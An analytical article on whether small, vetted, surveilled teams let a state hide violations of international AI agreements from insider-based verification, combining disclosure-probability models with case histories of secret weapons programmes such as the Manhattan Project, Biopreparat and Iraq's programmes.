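# Small vetted teams and the limits of insider-based verification of AI agreements

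## What insider-based verification is and why small teams threaten it

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement does what it promised. Nuclear inspectors use cameras, documents and site visits. Insider-based verification, or personnel-based verification, relies on people who know of a violation reporting it, giving it away in an interview or passing it to a foreign intelligence service. Researchers have proposed this approach for future international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). The main doubt is that a government planning to cheat can tell very few people, choose them for loyalty and watch them closely.

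### Why states might want to verify rules on AI

The argument for verified rules begins with risks that cross borders. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND: AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and people could lose control of highly capable systems. A state that takes precautions alone remains exposed to the systems of states that do not, and may have slowed its own industry for little gain. Rival governments can therefore refuse a limit they both want, because neither can tell whether the other would keep to it.

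In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute treats the same difficulty as a reason to talk but not sign an agreement. It argues that when cheating is hard to detect, an agreement constrains the party that honours it and gives the party that cheats an advantage. Both positions depend on how likely a violation is to be detected.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement of this kind yet. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. Some proposals go much further. Plan A, a scenario that ChinaTalk's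 *how trump and xi can do ai safety* describes as "wide-eyed", includes declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029.

A pause would be the hardest kind of AI agreement to verify. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which published a US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk in 2024. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told Shapira that today's verification technology could not confidently establish that China had stopped. Methods that rely on people are attractive largely because they need little new technology.

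### How insiders can reveal a violation

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the party that checks it. In an international agreement, the Prover would be a government, which would have to constrain the companies on its territory. The Verifier could be a rival state, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces, or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

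Under this scheme, the Prover declares its large computing clusters and what it runs on them, and the Verifier tests whether the declarations are true and complete. "Large" means thousands of high-end AI chips, used for several months. A covert project is prohibited activity that the Prover hides from the Verifier. It could involve a false declaration, secret use of a declared cluster, or a cluster that the Prover never declared.

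The paper sets out six verification layers, each a set of mechanisms meant to detect violations without relying on the other layers. Three layers use hardware, such as security features inside chips or meters that record power use, and the other three use people.

A whistleblower programme is an office that receives and investigates reports of violations and protects or rewards those who make them. An employee chooses to tell the Verifier something, but need not understand its full meaning. For example, an engineer who believes that a training run is lawful may still remember details that contradict what the employer declared. The term "knowing insider" therefore covers anyone who knows enough to reveal a violation, whether or not they recognise it as one.

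Staff may disclose information unintentionally in interviews. The Verifier questions them on a narrow, agreed range of subjects and looks for inconsistencies in their answers. Employees can agree on a false story beforehand, but Baker and colleagues suggest that they may struggle to tell it convincingly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie-detection technology because it could be abused, while Scher includes research into it among 28 candidate mechanisms, cautioning that some of the 28 may prove undesirable.

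National intelligence activities need no cooperation from the Prover. They include recruiting human sources, intercepting communications and hacking computers, so evidence can emerge even if no insider comes forward. Baker and colleagues emphasise national intelligence agencies because states have spent decades building them, and because the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them rather than through its own work. But other parties to the agreement find it hard to check claims that rest on secret sources, and states with weak intelligence services would have to rely on the findings of states with strong ones.

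### The shared premise and its appeal

All three mechanisms depend on large groups finding it difficult to collude without a disclosure or a leak. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, and the number who could expose a violation depends on its type. A false declaration about work in a known data centre might be visible only to the researchers on that work, the officials who ordered it and the specialists who defeated any technical checks. A hidden data centre also involves builders, guards, maintenance staff, chip and energy suppliers, and procurement and accounting staff.

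Personnel-based methods are also cheap, have precedents and could be ready at short notice. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined Prover could circumvent the hardware layers until research has made substantial progress. Personnel-based methods can help protect the hardware layers too, because anyone who finds a flaw in a chip, tampers with a sensor or swaps a design at the factory might talk.

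Scher, who writes about restricting AI research rather than large computing runs, similarly judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

These are analysts' judgements, and nobody has tested them on a real AI agreement. Baker and colleagues drew on published literature and 18 expert interviews, and released their paper before formal peer review. Their list of open research problems includes nothing on the three personnel-based layers, partly because their research was unclassified. The paper therefore gives the least detail on how to test the layers that look most ready for use.

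### The small-team objection

Baker and colleagues raise the central objection themselves, in one sentence. Counterintelligence may hinder methods that rely on people, for example if a violator involves only "a small group of well-vetted and surveilled individuals", "though there are potential countermeasures". They add that the violator might do this for security reasons. Governments also keep many lawful military projects to small cleared groups, so finding such a group does not by itself show a Verifier that it is breaking a rule.

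The strategy combines several kinds of protection:

- **Small numbers** leave fewer people who could speak.
- **Selection for loyalty** lowers the disclosure rate, which is the chance that one knowing insider reveals the violation to the Verifier in one year.
- **Surveillance** makes contact with the Verifier more dangerous and may block it altogether. Baker and colleagues point out that standard tools for secure internet communication do not protect someone whose room is under video surveillance or whose computer is compromised.
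- **Compartmentalisation**, which means giving each worker only the information their own task needs, reduces what any one person could tell.

Screening recruits for loyalty may substantially reduce the chance that an insider reports a violation. In the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, Scher and colleagues argue that whistleblowers may be effective because people inside a secret project may themselves fear what they are building. A violator who screens for loyalty would try to exclude those people. But screening cannot rule out a later change of mind, because someone who joined in good faith may become alarmed as the system grows more capable.

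As countermeasures, Baker and colleagues discuss regular private meetings between staff and the Verifier, financial rewards, asylum, and a procedure that lets employees check their employer's declarations. But they write that it is unclear whether incentives would overcome a major effort to compartmentalise work and ensure loyalty, and they acknowledge that every accomplice might lie.

Baker and colleagues describe all six verification layers as largely independent, but a small, loyal team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies at the same time, because all three depend on the same few people. Intercepted communications and computer intrusion would be less affected, since they can work without a willing source. A regime with three personnel-based layers may therefore provide less protection against this strategy than three independent layers would.

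A violator still needs enough people to do the work. A team small enough to trust may be too small to build and run thousands of chips, and every added specialist could become an informant. Small-scale AI deployment needs few people, and Baker and colleagues consider personnel-based verification layers unlikely to be robust against it. They also warn that AI systems may take over work that human engineers now do. That would let a violator keep its team small while giving up less capability.

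### What it means to defeat verification

A claim that small teams "defeat" insider-based verification can mean three different things.

If nobody reports a secret project, interviews reveal nothing and intelligence services find no source, the Verifier sees the same thing it would see under compliance. The silence could also mean that deterrence is working, since the draft treaty's notes expect the mere possibility of whistleblowing to discourage violations. Even after five years of hearing nothing, the Verifier cannot tell from the silence alone whether the regime has prevented violations or failed to detect them.

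**Evidence appears too late to matter.** A large training run takes months, so a violator may need only months of secrecy to obtain a prohibited model. A disclosure two years later would expose the breach but not prevent it. How soon a disclosure must come depends on the rule. If the violation is a hidden data centre that is still operating, a late report can still stop its further use.

An informant may offer evidence that nobody can confirm. The informant may be mistaken, or may invent a story for a reward, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. If a report is ambiguous, the Verifier could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation or demand that certain clusters be paused temporarily. If the Prover refused to cooperate, that could count against it, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

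The success of such steps depends on what there is to find. A report of a data centre's location directs inspectors to a building full of equipment, but a report of prohibited research may lead them to very little. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two prominent AI models with less computing capacity than that of eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Legal access can also be weaker in practice than on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states request short-notice inspections of any facility, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one.

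### Who could vet and watch a team

Scher distinguishes three kinds of violator, and they differ greatly in their hold over staff.

A covert state project is highly competent at security, may have secret data centres and may be entirely unknown to the Verifier. Scher compares it to a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Such a project can use the full strategy because a government can investigate recruits through its security services, punish disclosure by law, monitor communications and restrict travel. The government may also be able to direct chip designers, data centre operators and AI companies to support the deception.

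An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is known to the Verifier, highly competent at AI and generally law-abiding. The Verifier knows where its offices are and can ask to interview its staff. The company can screen applicants, divide up access to information and monitor work devices, as many companies already do. It normally lacks a state's power over what employees do outside work, and it cannot imprison them. This changes if a government backs a violation and lends the company its security services.

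A rogue researcher, perhaps an academic with an ideological motive, has few resources. Scher expects such people to progress slowly, or only through a new approach to AI, if at all. They can work with trusted friends, and shared conviction may keep the group quiet, but they have no organisation to run background checks or continuous surveillance. Some may reveal themselves by publishing their results. But a Verifier would have no cooperating employer through which to arrange interviews or reach potential whistleblowers.

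The full version of the small vetted team is therefore mainly an option for governments. Several kinds of evidence help in judging how well it would serve them. Formal models can show how group size and disclosure rates combine over time, but their results are only as good as the rates used. The history of secret weapons programmes shows what governments managed to hide and for how long, though it omits programmes that were never discovered. Whistleblower cases and reward programmes show why people report and what happens to them, while spy cases within security services show how often vetted and monitored employees have betrayed secrets.

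Lie detection experiments measure what an interviewer can learn from someone who intends to deceive, usually with much less at stake than in a treaty violation. Staffing data from AI projects indicate how small a capable team could be. Estimates for whole verification regimes give the chance of detection when human sources are combined with chip monitoring and other technical methods. These estimates have to rely heavily on expert judgement because no such regime has yet operated.

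## Models of group size, loyalty and secrecy

### The disclosure formula

A simple probability model shows how the size of a secret group, the loyalty of its members and the passage of time combine. Suppose there are N knowing insiders, each with the same yearly disclosure rate p. Suppose also that no insider's decision affects anyone else's. One person then stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. Over T years the secret has to survive NT person-years, so everyone stays silent with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one disclosure is

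1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The table applies this to a covert project that must stay secret for three years. The disclosure rates are illustrative.

| Knowing insiders | Disclosure rate per year | Chance of a disclosure in three years | Chance of a violation after three silent years, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.001 | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 77.7% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 0.01 | 59.5% | 4.3% |

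For small values of p, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p, N and T. Cutting the group from 500 people to 30 therefore has the same effect as keeping all 500 and making each about 17 times less likely to talk. The Verifier can also benefit from this relationship, because if asylum, rewards or safe channels raise the disclosure rate tenfold, a team of 30 becomes as likely to leak as a team of 300 was before.

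### What the Verifier learns from silence

Suppose the Verifier begins with a 10% suspicion that the Prover is running a covert project, and that nobody ever makes a false report. Out of 1,000 such situations, 900 involve compliance and produce no reports, and the other 100 involve a violation. If 30 people know about the violation and the disclosure rate is 0.001 per person per year, about 91 of those 100 violations also go unreported for three years. A Verifier that has heard nothing in that time is in one of 991 situations, 91 of which are violations, so its suspicion should fall only to 9.2%. With 500 insiders, only about 22 of the 100 violations go unreported, and suspicion should fall to 2.4%.

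At a disclosure rate of 0.001 per person per year, about 17 months of silence halves the odds of a violation if 500 people would have to know about it. If only 30 would have to know, halving the odds takes 23 years.

The Verifier does not observe N or p, and a careful violator would choose the small team. When interpreting silence, the Verifier should therefore assume the smallest and most loyal team that could do the work, rather than a team the size of an ordinary AI company. Silence is good evidence against a violation only if no small team could have carried it out.

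Small teams also make genuine reports harder to believe. Suppose each insider reports a real violation at a rate of 0.001 per year, and there is a 5% chance over three years that someone submits a false report, whether or not a violation exists. A report then raises the Verifier's suspicion from 10% to 64% if a real project would have 500 insiders, but only to 23% if it would have 30. A small team would produce fewer true reports, so a larger share of reports would be false.

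### Grimes's estimate of the disclosure rate

The formula needs a realistic value for p, and few people have tried to measure one. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from exposed scandals in order to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula for the chance L that a secret fails within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

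The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a year. Grimes treats it as the average number of exposures per year and assumes that they occur at random. For 30 people and a rate of 0.001, his formula gives 8.5% over three years, almost the same as the simpler one. For 500 people it gives 69% instead of 78%, because the bracketed term cannot exceed one exposure a year, however many people know.

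To estimate p, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out, and then solved for the rate.

| Exposed case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
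| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of these rates because he wanted the case most favourable to conspirators. At that rate, about 4 in a million, 500 people would have a 0.6% chance of a disclosure over three years. At the FBI rate, the chance would be 31%. At the lowest rate, up to 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure. The same formula gives a limit of 42 people at the FBI rate.

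The figure of 4 in a million is a lower bound, not a typical rate of disclosure. Grimes deliberately counted everyone who might have known, which makes each insider appear more discreet. He used the whole staff of the NSA, although he thought that far fewer knew of the surveillance programme, and the present-day officer corps of the entire US Public Health Service for a study run by one division. In the FBI case, he notes that only 28 examiners were directly involved in the misleading hair analysis. If only they knew, his method would give a rate of about 4,400 in a million. That narrower count is debatable, since the whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, exposed problems across the laboratory. At the higher rate, a team of 30 would have a 33% chance of a disclosure over three years, compared with 0.04% at the rate Grimes used.

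Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases behind the estimate are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so a sample of failures may make people look more likely to talk than they are. He also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study, which ran for 40 years, only from 1947. Grimes chose that date because he judged that the study became unethical only once penicillin could cure the men. Hagen rejects that judgement and adds that it has no bearing on how long people kept quiet. With 40 years in place of 25, Grimes's method gives a rate of 2.6 in a million, below the rate Grimes presented as the best case for conspirators.

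Compartmentalisation is a further problem, because the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many of its members understand what it is doing. For the theory that the moon landings were faked, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak and found that exposure would be 95% likely within four years. Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred would have been in a position to reveal a hoax. With 300 people, Grimes's formula and rate imply that exposure would take more than 2,400 years to become 95% likely.

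Hagen's last main objection is to the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also came forward. Little changed until Edward Snowden supplied documents in 2013. For verification, p should therefore be the rate of disclosures that convince someone. A Verifier may need less convincing than the public did, since it can use a vague report to decide where to look next.

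Of these errors, using only exposed secrets raises the estimate and counting whole institutions lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias from exposed cases but expects the true rate to be higher than his, citing the rapid exposure of Watergate, which involved relatively few people. He adds that lasting secrets probably survive more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. If he is right, a violator has good reason to keep its team small.

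His three cases also differ from exposing a treaty violation. In each, Americans revealed wrongdoing to their own country's press or authorities rather than passing a state secret to a rival government. Records of espionage by vetted staff are a closer comparison.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's criticism that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions concerned. A violator therefore faces a risk from colleagues in nearby offices, who may find out, as well as from the vetted team. These colleagues belong in N even though nobody chose them for loyalty.

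### Linked decisions, selection and turnover

The formula assumes that each insider decides independently whether to report a violation. In a real project, insiders share managers, news and working conditions. If the system they are building does something alarming, many may consider reporting at the same time. The Verifier needs only one report to learn of the violation, so nine more add little to the chance of detection, though they help with corroboration.

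Shared loyalty has a larger effect. Suppose the Verifier believes that the average disclosure rate is 0.001, but does not know whether this project has a loyal culture, with a rate of 0.0001, or a discontented one, with a rate of 0.0019. If both are equally likely, the chance of a disclosure from 500 people over three years is 54%, compared with 78% when the rate is certainly 0.001. The chance is lower because a leak was already likely at the average rate, so the higher rate raises the chance by less than the lower rate reduces it. Three years without a disclosure would then reduce a 10% suspicion only to 4.9%, about twice the level in the simple calculation. A large staff therefore provides less assurance when everyone might be staying quiet for the same reason.

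Unequal rates within a team matter much less by themselves. If 29 people would never talk and the thirtieth has a 3% chance of doing so each year, the chance of a disclosure over three years is 8.7%, almost the same as if that 3% were spread evenly across all 30. But a violator who identifies and removes the thirtieth person eliminates the risk, whereas removing one of 30 equally loyal people reduces it by only about a thirtieth. The value of vetting therefore depends on whether the people who would later talk can be identified in advance.

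Reducing the team size, N, also lowers the average leak rate, p, because a violator who needs only 30 people can take the most trusted candidates and leave out those most likely to leak. As a project grows, risk rises faster than headcount. The 31st recruit is probably a little less trusted than the 30th, and the 300th may have been hired because nobody else could do the job.

Turnover increases N because people who leave still know the secret. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the original paper, changed the formula for groups whose size varies. The original formula wrongly had the chance of failure peak and then decline as conspirators died, even though a secret that has come out does not become secret again. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40 and a rate of 5 in a million, the chance peaked at 38% after 29 years. The corrected formula adds up the risk over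 every year, so the total never falls, though it grows more slowly as the number of people who know declines. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

The same calculation can be applied to a project that replaces staff. Suppose a team always has 30 members and replaces six of them at the end of each year. Over three years, 42 people learn the secret, and they accumulate 108 person-years of knowledge, compared with 90 if nobody is replaced. At a constant rate of 0.001 per person-year, the chance of a disclosure rises only from 8.6% to 10.2%. But if former members escape surveillance and disclose at a rate of 0.01, the chance reaches 24%. A violator can limit this risk by keeping people on the project or by continuing to watch them after they leave, but either measure may cause resentment among some of the people whose loyalty it most needs.

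### Why anonymity fails when few people know

A whistleblower programme's promise never to reveal its sources gives them little protection in a small group. If 500 insiders know the secret, a report leaves 500 suspects, but a team of 30 has at most 30. Compartmentalisation may reduce the list to two or three, because the details in the report show which documents or rooms its source had access to. Potential informants can work this out beforehand, so members of a smaller team may be less likely to disclose even if they are no more loyal. If cutting the team from 500 to 30 also halves the disclosure rate to 0.0005 per person per year, the chance of a disclosure over three years falls to 4.4%.

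The Verifier can expose a source by acting on the report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game with three players. An agent may misbehave, a monitor can observe the agent and send a message, and a principal decides whether to intervene. In an AI agreement, these would be the Prover, the insider and the Verifier. The principal cannot verify the message, and the agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. When the principal intervenes only after complaints, every intervention reveals that the monitor complained, so the agent can use this threat to deter complaints. In this model, a principal who responds too readily to information therefore stops receiving it.

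Their remedy is for the Verifier to protect the source by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes holding back after receiving one. For example, suppose the Prover thinks there is a 5% chance that an insider has reported something. If the Verifier inspects after every report and only then, an inspection makes the Prover certain that there was a report. If the Verifier instead inspects after half of all reports, and also 20% of the time when it has received none, an inspection raises the Prover's suspicion only to about 12%.

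This protection requires the Verifier to leave half of the genuine reports unanswered for a time and to spend effort on sites where nothing is wrong. It also works only if inspections are routine. The first short-notice inspection ever requested under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, would look like a response to specific information.

Unpredictable inspections protect a source least when the site is hidden. A Verifier can visit declared data centres at random, but it would not arrive at an undeclared one by chance. The Prover would know that the Verifier had learned about the site somehow, and the source would be safer only if satellite images or power records could plausibly explain the visit. A ruthless government might also punish people it thought were 12% likely to be the source. Punishing a whole team of 30 would set the project back, though, if it could not replace its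 specialists.

### The cost of keeping people uninformed

Compartmentalisation can reduce N without reducing the workforce. If 500 people work on a project but only 30 know enough to reveal the violation, N should be 30. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's *How to Organize Crime* (2008) models the trade-off between efficiency and secrecy in criminal organisations. Sharing information widely makes an organisation more efficient, in particular by strengthening trust among members who have to sustain their cooperation themselves, but it also leaves the organisation more exposed to the police. Depending on how these effects balance, the best structure may be a hierarchy or a set of separate cells.

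A government project depends less on mutual trust than a criminal gang does, because it can use contracts, salaries and courts to hold people to their tasks. But its engineers still need to share information. Someone who does not know what a system is for may find it harder to diagnose a fault in it, and two cells may unknowingly repeat each other's work.

Delay raises the risk of disclosure because time enters the formula in the same way as headcount. Thirty people working for three years and 15 people working for six both accumulate 90 person-years of knowledge, and at the same disclosure rate they face the same risk. If a project needs a fixed amount of labour from people who know its purpose, a smaller team does not by itself reduce the risk, because the work takes longer. A job that takes 500 people three years would take 30 equally productive people 50 years. The small-team strategy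 works when the job needs little informed labour, when most workers can remain ignorant of its purpose, or when selection and surveillance lower the disclosure rate p. The number of people an AI project needs is therefore as important as their loyalty.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac's analysis accounts for how enforcement can change a secret organisation's structure. If a Verifier gets better at recruiting senior staff, a violator may divide knowledge among more cells. The Verifier could then gain more from interviews that piece together fragments, because compartmentalisation protects a project better against a single informant who knows the whole story than against an interviewer who compares 50 partial accounts.

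### A race between concealment and detection

Technology can shift the balance between secrecy and detection even if the insiders stay the same. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model a race between technologies that help states develop nuclear weapons in secret and those that help others detect them. They expect AI to contribute to both. For example, it may improve the analysis of satellite images, but it may also replace some of the skilled staff that a weapons programme once needed, which would leave fewer people who could reveal it.

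Their Relative Advantage Index is a score for concealment minus a score for detection. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30. Concealment then follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional steps. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

This gives a 55% chance of detection when the scores are equal, 98% when detection leads by 10 points, and 12% when concealment leads by 10. When the scores are close, a modest technological change can therefore move a regime from near-certain detection to a low chance of it.

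Allison and Herzog assume that states begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year and calculate how many would escape detection over ten years. The accelerated case adds three large improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores.

| Initial doubling time of concealment technology | Undetected attempts, ordinary detection | Undetected attempts, accelerated detection |
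|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly but barely affects it when concealment improves fastest. The scores have no natural unit, and the authors present the model as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast. They support the rate of 0.05 partly with a count of secret programmes that other countries have uncovered since 1991. The count omits any programme that stayed hidden, the same gap Hagen identifies in Grimes's sample.

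The model does not include insiders, but they could contribute to its 10% minimum chance of detection, which applies however good concealment becomes. A team of 30 with an annual disclosure rate of 0.001 per person would supply most of that minimum over three years. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Their published formula does not support this, because the chance of escaping detection would fall only from at most 90% to at most 85%, reducing the expected number of undetected attempts by about 6%. Halving that number would require a minimum of 55%, which 30 insiders could provide over three years at an annual disclosure rate of about 0.009 per person.

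States may also attempt more violations when they expect to escape detection. In a second set of calculations, Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise to up to four times its starting value once concealment is far ahead of detection. Undetected attempts in the fastest scenario increase from 0.40 to 1.44 with ordinary detection, and accelerated detection lowers them only to 0.90. Allison and Herzog chose a size for this effect that seemed plausible, and had no historical precedent to measure it against.

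The same feedback would leave a Verifier less reassured by silence. If confidence in small teams made violations twice as likely, the Verifier's starting suspicion would be 20% instead of 10%. Three years of silence from a possible team of 30, at a disclosure rate of 0.001, would lower that suspicion only to 18.6%.

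## Secret weapons programmes: who knew, who talked and when

Secret weapons programmes are a better comparison for small vetted teams than the three American scandals behind Grimes's estimate, because anyone who revealed a programme gave away a state secret, often to a foreign government, and risked prison or death.

The table gives two dates for the end of secrecy because foreign governments often suspected a programme many years before they had detailed evidence of it.

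| Programme | People involved | Work began | Serious suspicion abroad | Detailed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, atomic bomb | 125,310 at peak | 1942 | Early 1940s | By 1945, through Soviet spies |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | About 30,000 | 1973 | 1979–80 | 1989, through a defector |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons | About 400 at a time | 1971 | 1977 | 1993, through its own announcement |
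| Israel, nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at the main site | Late 1950s | 1960 | 1986, through a former technician |
| Taiwan, nuclear weapons | No reliable count | Late 1960s | 1970s | 1988, through a CIA informant |
| Iraq, nuclear weapons | Thousands | 1981 | From the start | 1991, through inspections after a war |
| Iraq, biological weapons | No reliable count | 1985 | By 1990 | 1995, after a defection |
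| Iran, uranium enrichment | No reliable count | 1985 | 1990s | 2002, through an exile group |
| Syria, nuclear reactor | No reliable count | About 2001 | About 2006 | 2007, through stolen photographs |

The median time from start to detailed exposure is 16 years. Some starting dates are debatable because early research can also serve civilian purposes. The programmes' legal obligations differed too. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, and Iraq, Iran, Syria and Taiwan had accepted limits on nuclear work. Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, so neither had to let inspectors into its weapons plants.

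### The Manhattan Project: a huge workforce and a few informed spies

The US atomic bomb project had 125,310 contractor employees at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* gives a peak of nearly 129,000, including military personnel. Because of turnover, the total number of people who worked on the project was much larger. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, lost about 20% of its workers each month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, almost four times the peak workforce.

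Few Manhattan Project workers could have revealed that the United States was building an atomic bomb. Most built or operated plants whose purpose they did not know. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, had a couple of thousand people at most. The government checked recruits' backgrounds and rejected many applicants for the large sites. At Los Alamos, it housed scientists with their families, monitored their communications and kept working groups apart.

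Manhattan Project counterintelligence agents still investigated more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached someone unauthorised, about one for every 320 people who ever worked there. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. These figures come from the project's official history, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, agents became concerned about clergymen in the South who were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The official history attributes discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops, and less to the threat of punishment.

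The damaging disclosures came from cleared people who understood the work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on Soviet spying, describes how the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union copied the design for its first nuclear test, and having a second source helped convince Soviet officials that it was not American disinformation. In total, spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material.

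Fuchs and Hall had not hidden their politics especially well. Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany, and Hall was a communist who had worked as a labour organiser at university. The essay blames the lapse on divided responsibility for counterintelligence and a wartime shortage of talent, which kept the project from being choosy. A violator that needs rare skills may face the same problem.

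Four known Soviet sources worked at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. Four sources among roughly 2,000 people over two years gives a disclosure rate of about 0.001 per person per year, the rate used in the earlier examples. The estimate leaves out any unidentified spies, and wartime sympathy for the Soviet Union may have made the rate unusually high.

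Most Americans did not learn the Manhattan Project's purpose until August 1945, but insiders had already chosen to give its best design to the Soviet Union. Hall told his Soviet contacts that their country should keep up with progress on the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. An AI researcher might likewise give information to a rival government out of fear that one side was gaining too much power. That researcher could convey much less than Hall did, perhaps only the location of an undeclared data centre, because a Verifier does not have to copy the system.

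US counterintelligence took years to find the spies. British and American analysts identified Fuchs only in 1949, by comparing decrypted Soviet cables with his known movements. A violator of an AI agreement may likewise fail to identify an informant in time to stop the disclosure, even with continuous surveillance.

### Large violations hidden for a decade

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence that a government can hide a very large treaty violation. In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian medicines. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, later said it had about 30,000 staff. The civilian cover let workers explain their laboratories to neighbours and let the state buy equipment openly.

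Foreign governments had grounds for suspicion from 1979, when anthrax bacteria accidentally released from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders could not establish the cause without access to the city, and they could not infer the size of the programme from one accident.

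In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described work on plague and other agents and revealed how much of the programme ran under civilian cover. The state had trusted him to run the institute and to travel abroad. Biopreparat had by then existed for sixteen years, and thousands of other people had known parts of the secret, but none is known to have given a Western government a comparable account.

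Iraq hid an equally ambitious programme while inspectors were visiting the country. It began secret work on uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. The IAEA regularly inspected declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported no diversion, but its inspectors had no right to search undeclared buildings. Teams with wider powers found the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi defector had told the United States about the enrichment equipment, and inspectors photographed Iraqis trying to remove it by truck.

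Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, contrasts specialists' shock at the scale of the Iraqi programme with the mild reaction to South Africa's revelation two years later. Foreign governments had long suspected that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but they did not know how much it had built or by which methods. For an AI agreement, the scale of a covert project could matter more than its existence, since a few researchers testing ideas would call for a different response from a hidden cluster of thousands of chips.

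Iraq hid its biological programme through four more years of inspections, which included interviews with its scientists. Inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) noticed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

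The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Afraid of what he would disclose, Iraq led inspectors to a chicken farm holding more than half a million pages of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. Family ties and a senior position had not kept Kamel loyal. But inspectors had used trade records to get the first admission from Iraq before he left, so the case does not show that a defector succeeded where technical work had failed. His defection was valuable partly because Iraq knew that inspectors were checking its story and could use whatever he told them.

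### South Africa: a small team that nobody is known to have betrayed

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is the closest historical match to a small vetted team. Research into nuclear explosives began in 1971, officially for use in mining, and three engineers did the theoretical and ballistic work. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that a small group then moved to an explosives plant in the Cape Province. An official from Armscor, the state arms company, doubts that even the plant's managers knew what the group was working on.

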